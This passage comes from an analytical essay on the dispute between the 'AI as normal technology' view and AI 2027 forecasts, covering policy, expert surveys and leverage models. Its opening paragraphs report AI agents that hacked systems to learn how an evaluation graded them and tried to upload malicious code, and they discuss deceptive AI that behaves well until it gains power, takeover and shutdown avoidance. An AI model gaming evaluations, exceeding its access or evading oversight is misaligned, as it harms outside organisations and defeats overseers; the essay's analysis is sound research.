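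Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to catch dangerous systems early. In their example, someone sends a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. Such caution would not catch a system that behaved well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help detect it.

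The break-ins of 2026 pose a difficulty for this argument. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face hack to find out how an evaluation was grading them, and that others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. The paper presents its view of these events as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

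Better access controls might have prevented much of this, which supports limiting power. But the agents caused trouble for outside organisations during testing, before anyone had chosen to adopt them, whereas the 2025 essay holds that the risks come mainly from deployment. The companies running the tests also presumably knew more about containing AI than a hospital or a welfare department would.

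The essay also leaves out military AI, on the ground that it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable for one essay, but it leaves a large gap in a forecast of gradual adoption. The AI Futures Project expects armed forces to be among the fastest adopters, and their rivals may take advantage if they are cautious.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capability in few hands. Governments could do this by controlling chip exports, requiring licences to build powerful models, or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a handful of companies held all the powerful AI, officials could watch them closely.

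Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions on who can build capable models would last. Many organisations have published the code, data and methods for building them, and the cost of training keeps falling. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Tighter restrictions also make everyone more dependent on a few models, so one flaw can affect thousands of products. In the 2000s, worms spread through computers all over the world because so many ran Microsoft Windows. Secrecy also fails badly if somebody steals or leaks the model.

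Resilience is the capacity of many separate defences and institutions to absorb harm and recover from it. In phishing, for example, an attacker sends a fake email to steal a password. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so making the model refuse would mostly inconvenience marketers. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training, by contrast, work whether a human or an AI wrote the message.

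The two approaches overlap more than one might expect from the argument between them. Narayanan and Kapoor divide their proposals into those that would help in every future and those that would help only in some.

| Policy | If people can keep control of AI as a tool | If superintelligent AI might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
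| Licences and bans on open-weight models | Concentrates power and weakens other defences | Might help contain it |
| Open models, more competition, several regulators | Spreads power and gives defenders better tools | Might make it harder to control |

The bottom two rows show why the authors think compromise is unlikely to work. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The measures would leave a few companies very powerful and closely tied to government, all to protect the public from a danger that never existed. Those companies would be well placed to do the kind of harm that worries people who put institutions first.

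One could try to settle this with expected values. Let p be the probability that superintelligence would escape without strict controls. Suppose the controls would do 20 times as much good in that case as they would do harm in the other. They are then worth having if

20p > 1 − p

which means if p is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Somebody who puts p at 1 per cent should oppose the controls, and somebody who puts it at 20 per cent should support them.

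Narayanan and Kapoor reject choosing AI policies by weighing the estimated probability and size of harms and benefits. There is no record of similar events or precise model on which to base the probabilities, and people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The size of the harm and the benefit is just as uncertain. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that others can reasonably reject. They prefer policies that would still do some good, or at least no damage, if the assumptions behind them are false.

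This is a good argument for starting with the top row of the table, but it is less helpful with the other two. A government that allows open-weight models is in practice betting that p is low, even if no official ever states an estimate. The paper recommends pursuing the policies in the bottom row cautiously and being ready to change course. But changing course would be hardest where it mattered most, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it.

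### When there is little time to adapt

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered the writer Derek Thompson in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Thompson had called their original essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI he had seen, and then asked what would happen if it was wrong. He agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought it could quickly become dangerous in many new areas.

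In their reply, they clarify that slow diffusion does not protect anyone from attackers, because a criminal can use a new tool without persuading a committee or redesigning a workflow. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore bases its argument about misuse on the balance between attack and defence. This weakens the link between the economic forecast and the priority given to institutions, since a person can be right that AI will change offices slowly and still be wrong about how soon hospitals will face much better hackers.

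The essay calls an intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools others misuse
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

None of these rules out a measure, but each means it needs a stronger justification. The authors don't object strongly to export controls on chips, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. They are much more worried about where a serious attempt at nonproliferation would lead. Nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material to control, so they expect that governments attempting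 nonproliferation would keep demanding more power over what people may build and publish.

Some history supports putting institutions first. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that all encryption include a way for officials to read private messages. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Tools that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years, and defenders have made excellent use of them even though anyone can download them. The transition to a networked world was still rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

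The most serious objection is that society may not have time to adapt. Hospitals and power grids need years to replace old systems, while AI may produce new kinds of attack every few months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and small government agencies will be at real risk. But they argue that restrictions would gain very little time, because open-weight models and public access put the public at most a few months behind the leading companies. If restrictions can gain only a few months, the urgent task is to strengthen defences now.

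Suppose only one company has a model that can break into hospital networks, open models will match it in six months, and the hospitals need 24 months to fix their systems. If they start today, they will be exposed for 18 months. A restriction that delays the open models by another three months would cut this to 15. If the hospitals had started a year earlier, they would have been exposed for only six months. On these invented numbers, the earlier start reduces exposure by four times as much as the restriction.

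So the reply is a good argument against relying on restrictions, but it doesn't show that resilience will be ready in time. In the example, hospitals are still exposed for more than a year even if everyone acts today. If new models make a different attack possible every six months, hospitals that need two years for each repair never catch up. Some defences, such as backups and better patching, would help against many attacks at once, but they need money and staff too.

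Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult. It requires legislatures to allocate funds and many agencies to cooperate, and they think the US federal government is bad at both. Restricting a few AI companies requires only a decision by the president. They want the country to fix its normal process of government anyway, because governing every later technology will depend on it. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could agree with all of this and still conclude that the fix will come too late.

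The reply also applies only to threats from people who get a capability after a leading company has it. If the company's own model is the threat, there is no six-month warning.

### What recursive self-improvement would change

The position on the danger of self-improving AI has shifted. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began improving its own capabilities. They said the path from a better model to an effect on society is long and gives people many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a better design can't remove them.

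By July 2026, Narayanan was stating his position more cautiously, calling the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He wasn't very worried about the possibility, because he thinks people wrongly treat several achievements as one. An AI that built its own successor might still not match humans in every kind of thinking, transform the economy or become superintelligent.

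His example is medicine, where developing a treatment often takes clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and computing inside a laboratory can't replace those trials. He also thinks many tasks resemble predicting the weather a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible for any intelligence. Today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades as organisations learn to use them, so no particular laboratory milestone would put everybody out of work.

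Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view that superintelligence would change the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Clinical trials are a good reason to doubt this for medicine, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could take control. In *AI 2027*, that happens before physical technology has changed much.

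Narayanan thinks people should use laws and political effort to prevent scenarios of that kind from ever starting. If AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, he says, the result would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the systems had good goals. He thinks that people who treat such a future as inevitable and merely hope for alignment have given up too early. His position relies on institutions first, even in a world with extremely capable AI. That would be hard for them to do, since every company would have a reason to hand over a little more control to AI than its competitors.

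In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that people can keep control of AI without checking every task, provided they keep enough points of oversight in the process as a whole. He thinks "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors in a closed loop, could remove those points and cause human control to fail. He suggested that regulators target this loop, and considered that more important and more practical than rules based on how much computing power a company uses.

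Such a rule would be precautionary, which is one of the three features that the May essay treats with suspicion. It might avoid the other two, because it would restrict the companies running the loop and a legislature could pass it in the ordinary way. But the legislature would have to act before the loop closed, based on a forecast.

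## Where the disagreement lies: a joint statement and four studies

Narayanan and Kapoor openly use their forecast to argue for their priorities, and so does the AI Futures Project. But their different forecasts may not be the reason their priorities differ. They could also disagree about how AI systems would behave, how well people respond to danger, or which harms matter most. One way to find out is to bring the two sides together to discuss their differences.

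### What both sides signed

In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a list of agreements. Three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* edited the list until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November.

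Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI automates one part of a job, some other part becomes the bottleneck. Suppose AI did 70 per cent of the work in a research project instantly. The other 30 per cent would take as long as before, so the project would go at most 3.3 times as fast. If AI did 95 per cent, the limit would be 20 times. This higher limit fits with a footnote in which the *AI 2027* authors say AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

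They also agree that strong AGI built and deployed within a decade would not be normal. It would be better than people at moving on to new tasks, so it would do the last 30 per cent too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

So both sides accept the same conditional claim but disagree about whether its condition will be met. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team thought it more likely than not that companies would automate AI research and reach superintelligence within ten years. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland. Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

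This is good evidence that forecasts matter to the dispute, but part of the agreement comes from a definition. Kapoor and Narayanan treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. If strong AGI needs slow feedback from the real world, as they think, its early arrival would automatically refute their forecast. It is less clear whether the agreement covers a system that could do all of a company's AI research but had little contact with the world outside the company.

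The two sides support many of the same policies. They would require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test systems during and after training, and strengthen protections for whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who can follow what AI companies are doing. They would not let current AI control data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions, and they think a secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic. A funder could therefore pay for audits of AI companies without deciding which side is right.

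They also agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. But they disagree about how much to rely on control instead of alignment. *AI 2027* expects control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so here the forecast does change what should come first.

Two more technical disputes underlie this disagreement. One is whether bottlenecks outside the AI system, such as a shortage of real-world data, would hold back AI research even after AI had automated it. Kapoor and Narayanan think they would, but concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

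The other disagreement is over how much a benchmark score reveals about a model's ability to do real work. SWE-Bench, for instance, tests whether a model can fix problems in software. Kapoor and Narayanan think a model could beat humans on it and still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap but considers it smaller, and treats tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

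### How the joint predictions have fared

The statement includes several predictions with dates. Most are not due yet, but some already look much better than others.

| Joint prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI system may beat experts on every benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports | 2027 or 2028 | Models have largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 |
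| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Start of 2029 | It has not, but the *AI 2027* side now expects it much sooner |
| People will still do most jobs | Early 2029 | True so far |
| AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Already wrong in theoretical computer science |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Too early to tell |

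The predictions in the first and last rows are compatible with almost any outcome. Both sides called it "possible" that AI would master the benchmarks, and said they would not be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

The prediction about science was bolder, and it was proved wrong more than two years before its deadline. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own intellectual contribution to those ideas as minimal. People still checked and simplified the work, so one could argue about whether the AI acted "independently", but it would be odd not to call the result a discovery.

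Outside bottlenecks also matter unusually little in this kind of work, because a model can write a proof and have a computer check it without recruiting patients or building a factory. So the failure is strong evidence that AI can do original intellectual work, but weaker evidence that it can get around the limits Kapoor and Narayanan care most about.

The two sides have since moved further apart. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, partly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. In July 2026, Narayanan still expected gradual change. When they signed the statement, the two sides had different priorities but nearly the same forecast for the next three years. The difference in priorities therefore can't have come from that forecast, but it could have come from what they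 expected afterwards.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Five authors are a small sample. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) covers a larger one, made up of guests who discussed AI in long-form interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026.

Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value judgement. They then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a "root" if it would remain after the two speakers settled all the others.

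One comparison is between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Settling the first question would resolve four other disagreements between them.

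The table shows how often each kind of premise came up in two of the debates, and how often it was the underlying cause of a disagreement. Definitions make up the rest.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
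| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

On existential risk, forecasts and causal beliefs make up two thirds of the roots of disagreement. Guests spent a lot of time on current facts but disagreed about them much less than that would suggest. Koçak and colleagues conclude that opposing sides "rarely" divide over current facts. That seems right for jobs, but on existential risk nearly one root in five was factual.

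This doesn't prove that timelines drive the argument, because a "forecast" here is any claim about the future, not just a date for AGI. Causal beliefs are the largest group. Two people could both expect superhuman AI in 2028 and still disagree about whether it would try to take power, or whether other AI systems would stop it.

Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists and pessimists about one risk at a time, and didn't test how people choose between risks. A person who puts institutions first might be pessimistic about jobs, surveillance and extinction, and still want the next grant to go to welfare auditors.

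They did find that the pattern changes with the subject. In the debate about AI companions, forecasts were at the root of only 11 per cent of disagreements, and value judgements about a third. Guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine could count as real human connection. This debate had only 65 opposing conclusions, and the higher share of value judgements was not statistically significant. Still, arguments about harms that are already happening, like Robodebt, may depend less on forecasts than arguments about superintelligence do.

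The method has some weaknesses. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the models sorted the disagreements. Because speakers leave a lot unsaid, the models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value judgements and could have missed a real clash of values. The interviews also cover eight years, so some pairs set a guest from 2018 against one from 2026. Part of their disagreement about the future may arise only because the later guest knew what had happened in between.

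### Agreeing about 2100

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paired people who disagreed about AI and asked them to respond to each other's arguments. Over eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read, debated online and talked on video calls (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events, usually a year or two ahead. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

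The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
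| That AI exists by 2100 but people do not deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
| A year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups hardly converged. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave the political response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to take the risks seriously. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement didn't persist because people failed to listen.

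Yet the sceptics and the concerned group nearly agreed on whether powerful AI would exist by 2100, and the sceptics were slightly more confident that it would. But the sceptics expected it to take another few hundred years to displace humans as the main force in the world. They thought that AI would struggle with physical work, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy it.

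That looks like a disagreement about takeoff rather than timelines, but the question's wording means it could be both. Of two people who expect powerful AI by 2100, one might expect it in 2030 and the other in 2095, and the second will naturally think it unlikely to kill everyone by 2100. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

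The gap also shrank when the question covered more time and more kinds of harm. The median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30 per cent. For harm of this kind before 2100, the medians were 35 and 7.6 per cent, so much of the disagreement was about when such harm might occur.

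Participants came up with about 250 questions whose answers might bring them closer by 2030. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the middle pair of opponents. Most of this would come from the concerned person becoming less worried if the abilities did not appear. The sceptics would become much more worried if the abilities did appear, but they thought that very unlikely. The break-ins of 2026 are relevant, but breaking into another company's systems is only part of what the question requires.

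The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, gives a sensible reason not to expect much from any one question: if one question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Adversarial collaborations on other topics also show low convergence. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in similar projects said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said nobody's had, and about 41 per cent gave complicated answers.

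Participants disagreed about the danger even when given the same forecast. Asked what they would think if world economic growth passed 15 per cent in some year before 2070, ten said the risk of catastrophe would be higher, eight said lower and four saw no effect. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority saying lower. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerous AI, while others thought it would show that people had managed to control the AI.

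A low forecast didn't always mean a low priority, either. One sceptic saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die. Another called 1 per cent a high risk. The study didn't ask everyone how they would divide money or researchers, so it can't show how common this view was.

The sample is tiny, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed with each other. The researchers also warn that the answers were unstable. When people had only ten minutes to think, the concerned group treated two deadly AI incidents of increasing size as a very bad sign. With an hour, the median participant in that group thought the incidents would make an existential catastrophe less likely. The study is from 2023, so it can't show what the same people would say after the events of 2026.

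### Asking experts what worries them

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) came closer to asking about priorities. He surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about two thirds of them academics. He defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

About 42 per cent agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Safety researchers mostly disagreed, with an average of 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.18 for academics. These answers link distance and concern, but the statement combines the two, so disagreeing with it doesn't show when a person expects AGI. Someone who expects AGI next year would disagree, and so would someone who expects it in 2080 and wants to prepare now.

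At the same time, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two percentages add up to 119, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent agreed with both. They may have thought that researchers should worry about some other catastrophe, or that a few specialists should prepare for AGI while everyone else worked on more urgent problems. Either way, they show that people can expect AGI to be far off and still have some concern about catastrophe.

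Field found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own. People in the first cluster tended to want AGI sooner. Field calls these preferences "desired timelines", but they are about when somebody should build AGI, not when anyone expects it.

Some answers to an open-ended question came close to the institution-centred priority. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another worried about slow harm to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Neither answer includes a date for AGI.

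Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed responded, and safety researchers made up 9 per cent of the sample. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. Field suggests that sceptics may not know the safety literature, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as survival) had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which could explain the correlation.

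The newest study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

Experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than US$100 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than extinction. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies carried on as usual.

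| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Risks of both kinds are at the top of this list. Dangerous capabilities come first, but competition and concentration of power, which are mainly about what organisations do, have almost the same severity scores. The experts also thought that ordinary, cost-effective measures could reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities to 12 per cent, and from competition to 7 per cent. They gave governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks.

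Saeri and colleagues asked participants to rate the severity of risks only in areas they knew about. That was reasonable, but people tend to study the risks that worry them, and different groups rated different risks. When all participants could choose their top three concerns from the full list, their answers varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 per cent.

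These ratings don't show whether experts with short timelines chose different risks from experts with long ones. Saeri and colleagues fixed the period at five years and asked about severity, vulnerability, responsibility and concern, but not about when AGI would arrive or how hard each risk would be to reduce. The next grant might do more good if spent on a smaller risk with a cheap solution than on a severe risk that nobody can do anything about.

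### Do people choose the forecast that suits them?

It is still possible that people decide what matters first and then find a forecast to match. A researcher who has spent ten years on alignment has reason to like a forecast of AGI in 2028, because it makes the work urgent, while a forecast of 2080 is more convenient for someone who has spent that time on welfare algorithms.

The same correlation between forecast and priority could arise for innocent reasons. People may move into alignment research because they find short timelines convincing, or they may pick up both the forecast and the priority from colleagues whose judgement they trust.

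Koçak and colleagues study what people say and state that they make no claims about why. If a guest adopted a short timeline to defend an existing priority, the models would still record a disagreement about a forecast. This method could therefore make forecasts look more fundamental than they are. Field's survey has a similar problem, since it can show which beliefs go together but not which came first.

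The eight-week experiment has an advantage here because it measured forecasts more than once. None of the concerned participants raised their estimate and six lowered it, which is not what one would expect from people simply defending the importance of their work. But three of the six attributed their lower estimates to growing attention to AI risk, which is also a flattering belief for people in the field. Each group said the most informative event before 2030 would be its own kind of expert changing their mind. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would ignore it if leading alignment researchers changed their minds.

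Rosenberg and colleagues raise motivated reasoning as one possible explanation for the lack of convergence. They think the deference to peers has a more ordinary cause, though. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen new evidence. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

Revisions to the *AI 2027* forecasts are some evidence against the simplest version of the objection. Between April and November 2025, three forecasters moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. They published the changes even though the later dates made their own scenario look less urgent. That is hard to explain if they were only choosing convenient forecasts, though three people's candour is little evidence about everyone else.

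Researchers could test this better by asking the same people, several times over a few years, when they expect strong AGI and how they would divide a fixed budget between alignment and institutional work. If people usually changed their forecasts before their budgets, the objection would be much weaker. Researchers could also give randomly chosen participants new evidence about timelines and see whether they divided the money differently afterwards.

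Field ran a somewhat similar experiment, in which he randomly assigned participants one of four readings. These included part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which gives a dramatic account of rapid AI progress in the near future, and an ordinary news article for comparison. Participants' views barely changed. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't ask participants to divide a budget.

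## How a forecast becomes a division of effort

Suppose a funder can pay for one more team, either alignment researchers or people who audit government algorithms. A forecast can't settle the choice alone. The funder also needs to know how much good each team would do if powerful AI arrived early, and how much if it arrived late. That quantity is the work's leverage. The value of a kind of work is the sum, over possible futures, of each future's probability times the work's leverage there:

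value = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + (p₃ × L₃) + …

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two forecasters disagree only about whether AI that can do the research humans now do is likely to arrive after a short, medium or long wait.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage of work on superhuman AI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Leverage of work on institutions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First forecaster's probabilities | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
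| Second forecaster's probabilities | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the first forecaster, work on superhuman AI is worth (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.1 × 1) = 2.5, and work on institutions is worth 1.5. For the second, the values are reversed, so in this example the choice between the two depends only on the forecast.

If the leverage of institutional work in the short future rises from 1 to 2.5, perhaps because that future depends on whether a few companies let outside auditors in, the first forecaster's totals become 2.5 for work on superhuman AI and 2.4 for institutional work. The gap almost disappears, although the forecast hasn't changed. At a leverage of 2.7, institutional work would have the higher total, even though work on superhuman AI would still do more good in the future this forecaster thinks most likely.

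With the original numbers, anyone who thought the short future was more likely than the long one should have prioritized superhuman AI. After the change, they should do so only if they think the short future is more than four times as likely. Leverage can therefore matter as much as the forecast, but people have argued about it much less.

These totals apply only to the next team, not to the whole budget. Leverage usually falls as a field grows, so a large funder would fund the better kind of work until its value dropped to that of the other kind, then split the rest of the money between the two.

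### Who else will be working on it

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) used this reasoning to compare safety work for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. The paper assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises by the same amount each time the total work on it doubles. Under this assumption, one more researcher does ten times as much good in a field of 100 people as in a field of 1,000.

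His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the numbers. Their median guess was that the early future was 0.22 times as likely as the late one. But they thought current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early future, because people know more about what near-future AI will look like. They also expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work in total before anyone needed the answer. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early future was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one.

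Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If a 1 per cent increase in a field today is still a 1 per cent increase when AI arrives, the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median guess was that the late problem had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes the late problem about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two assumptions.

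The individual guesses varied so much that, in the first model, using the lowest answer to every question gives a ratio of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Perhaps nobody gave all the lowest or all the highest answers, but replacing one person's guesses with another's could easily reverse the recommendation.

The speed of takeoff also affects how many other people will work on a problem. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Shlegeris (2022) argued that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing, so people who already worry about extinction do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems go wrong first in ways that matter to the companies selling them, so those companies put many more researchers on the problem. The people who worried from the start then have to work out what the newcomers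 will miss.

Shlegeris gives the example of using existing AI systems to help judge a new system's answers. He once thought such methods needed safety researchers to champion them, but he came to think that companies would obviously try the simple versions anyway, though perhaps not push them far enough. A researcher who expects a slow takeoff should therefore look for the neglected part of the problem, while one who expects a fast takeoff can just try to solve it.

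If AI spreads gradually, one more person raising the alarm about institutional risk may add little, because regulators, journalists and trade unions will have years to notice the harm it does. But the number of people who notice a problem can be a poor guide to whether more help is needed. Journalists, tribunal members and government lawyers all saw problems with Robodebt, and it still ran for years. Someone with the power to stop the debt notices would probably have done more good than another critic.

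Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that technical safety research should mostly assume a fast takeoff, because so little other work would get done in one. In a slow takeoff, the public might come to care about AI as much as it does about climate change, and the total work might grow hundreds of times over. But they say it would be a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy, because the strategy might affect how fast the takeoff is.

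In the formula, this means some work changes the probabilities and not the leverage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity has a 70 per cent chance of keeping control in a fast takeoff and a 90 per cent chance in a slow one. A policy that makes a slow takeoff 10 percentage points more likely raises the overall chance by 2 points, without making either takeoff safer. The industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want is partly work of this kind. An analysis that treats the forecast as fixed would leave out that benefit.

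### Three dates for automated AI research

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor apply the idea of leverage in more detail in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they call a rough research note. They consider three dates by which AI might do all of AI research and development. Their medium date, 2035, is the last year that Cotton-Barratt counted as "soon".

| Full automation by the end of | Likely leader | The world at that point |
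|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading US companies | Much like January 2026, with little AI in government or outside the software industry |
| 2035 | Probably the US, but possibly China; perhaps a new company or a government project | Organisations have had about a decade to get used to AI at the 2026 level |
| 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | AI is deeply integrated into the economy, and many people may work on its risks |

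They expect takeoff from automated research to superintelligence to be slower if it starts later. One reason is that AI will probably automate software improvements first, and these can feed back into AI research faster than better chips or more chip factories can. Another is that if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI takes longer both to reach full automation and to go beyond it.

MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of improving the long-term future. "Takeover impact" comes from making AI less likely to take control from humans, and "trajectory impact" comes from making the future better if humans stay in control.

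takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if humans would waste the future anyway, and improving what humans would do with the future is worth less if AI will probably take over. Most arguments for focusing on short timelines consider only how much someone can reduce the risk of takeover.

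Each author estimated the value of a future without a takeover as the chance of ending up close to the best future possible. This requires four things to go right, and each author estimated the chance of each one, given that the earlier ones had gone right.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
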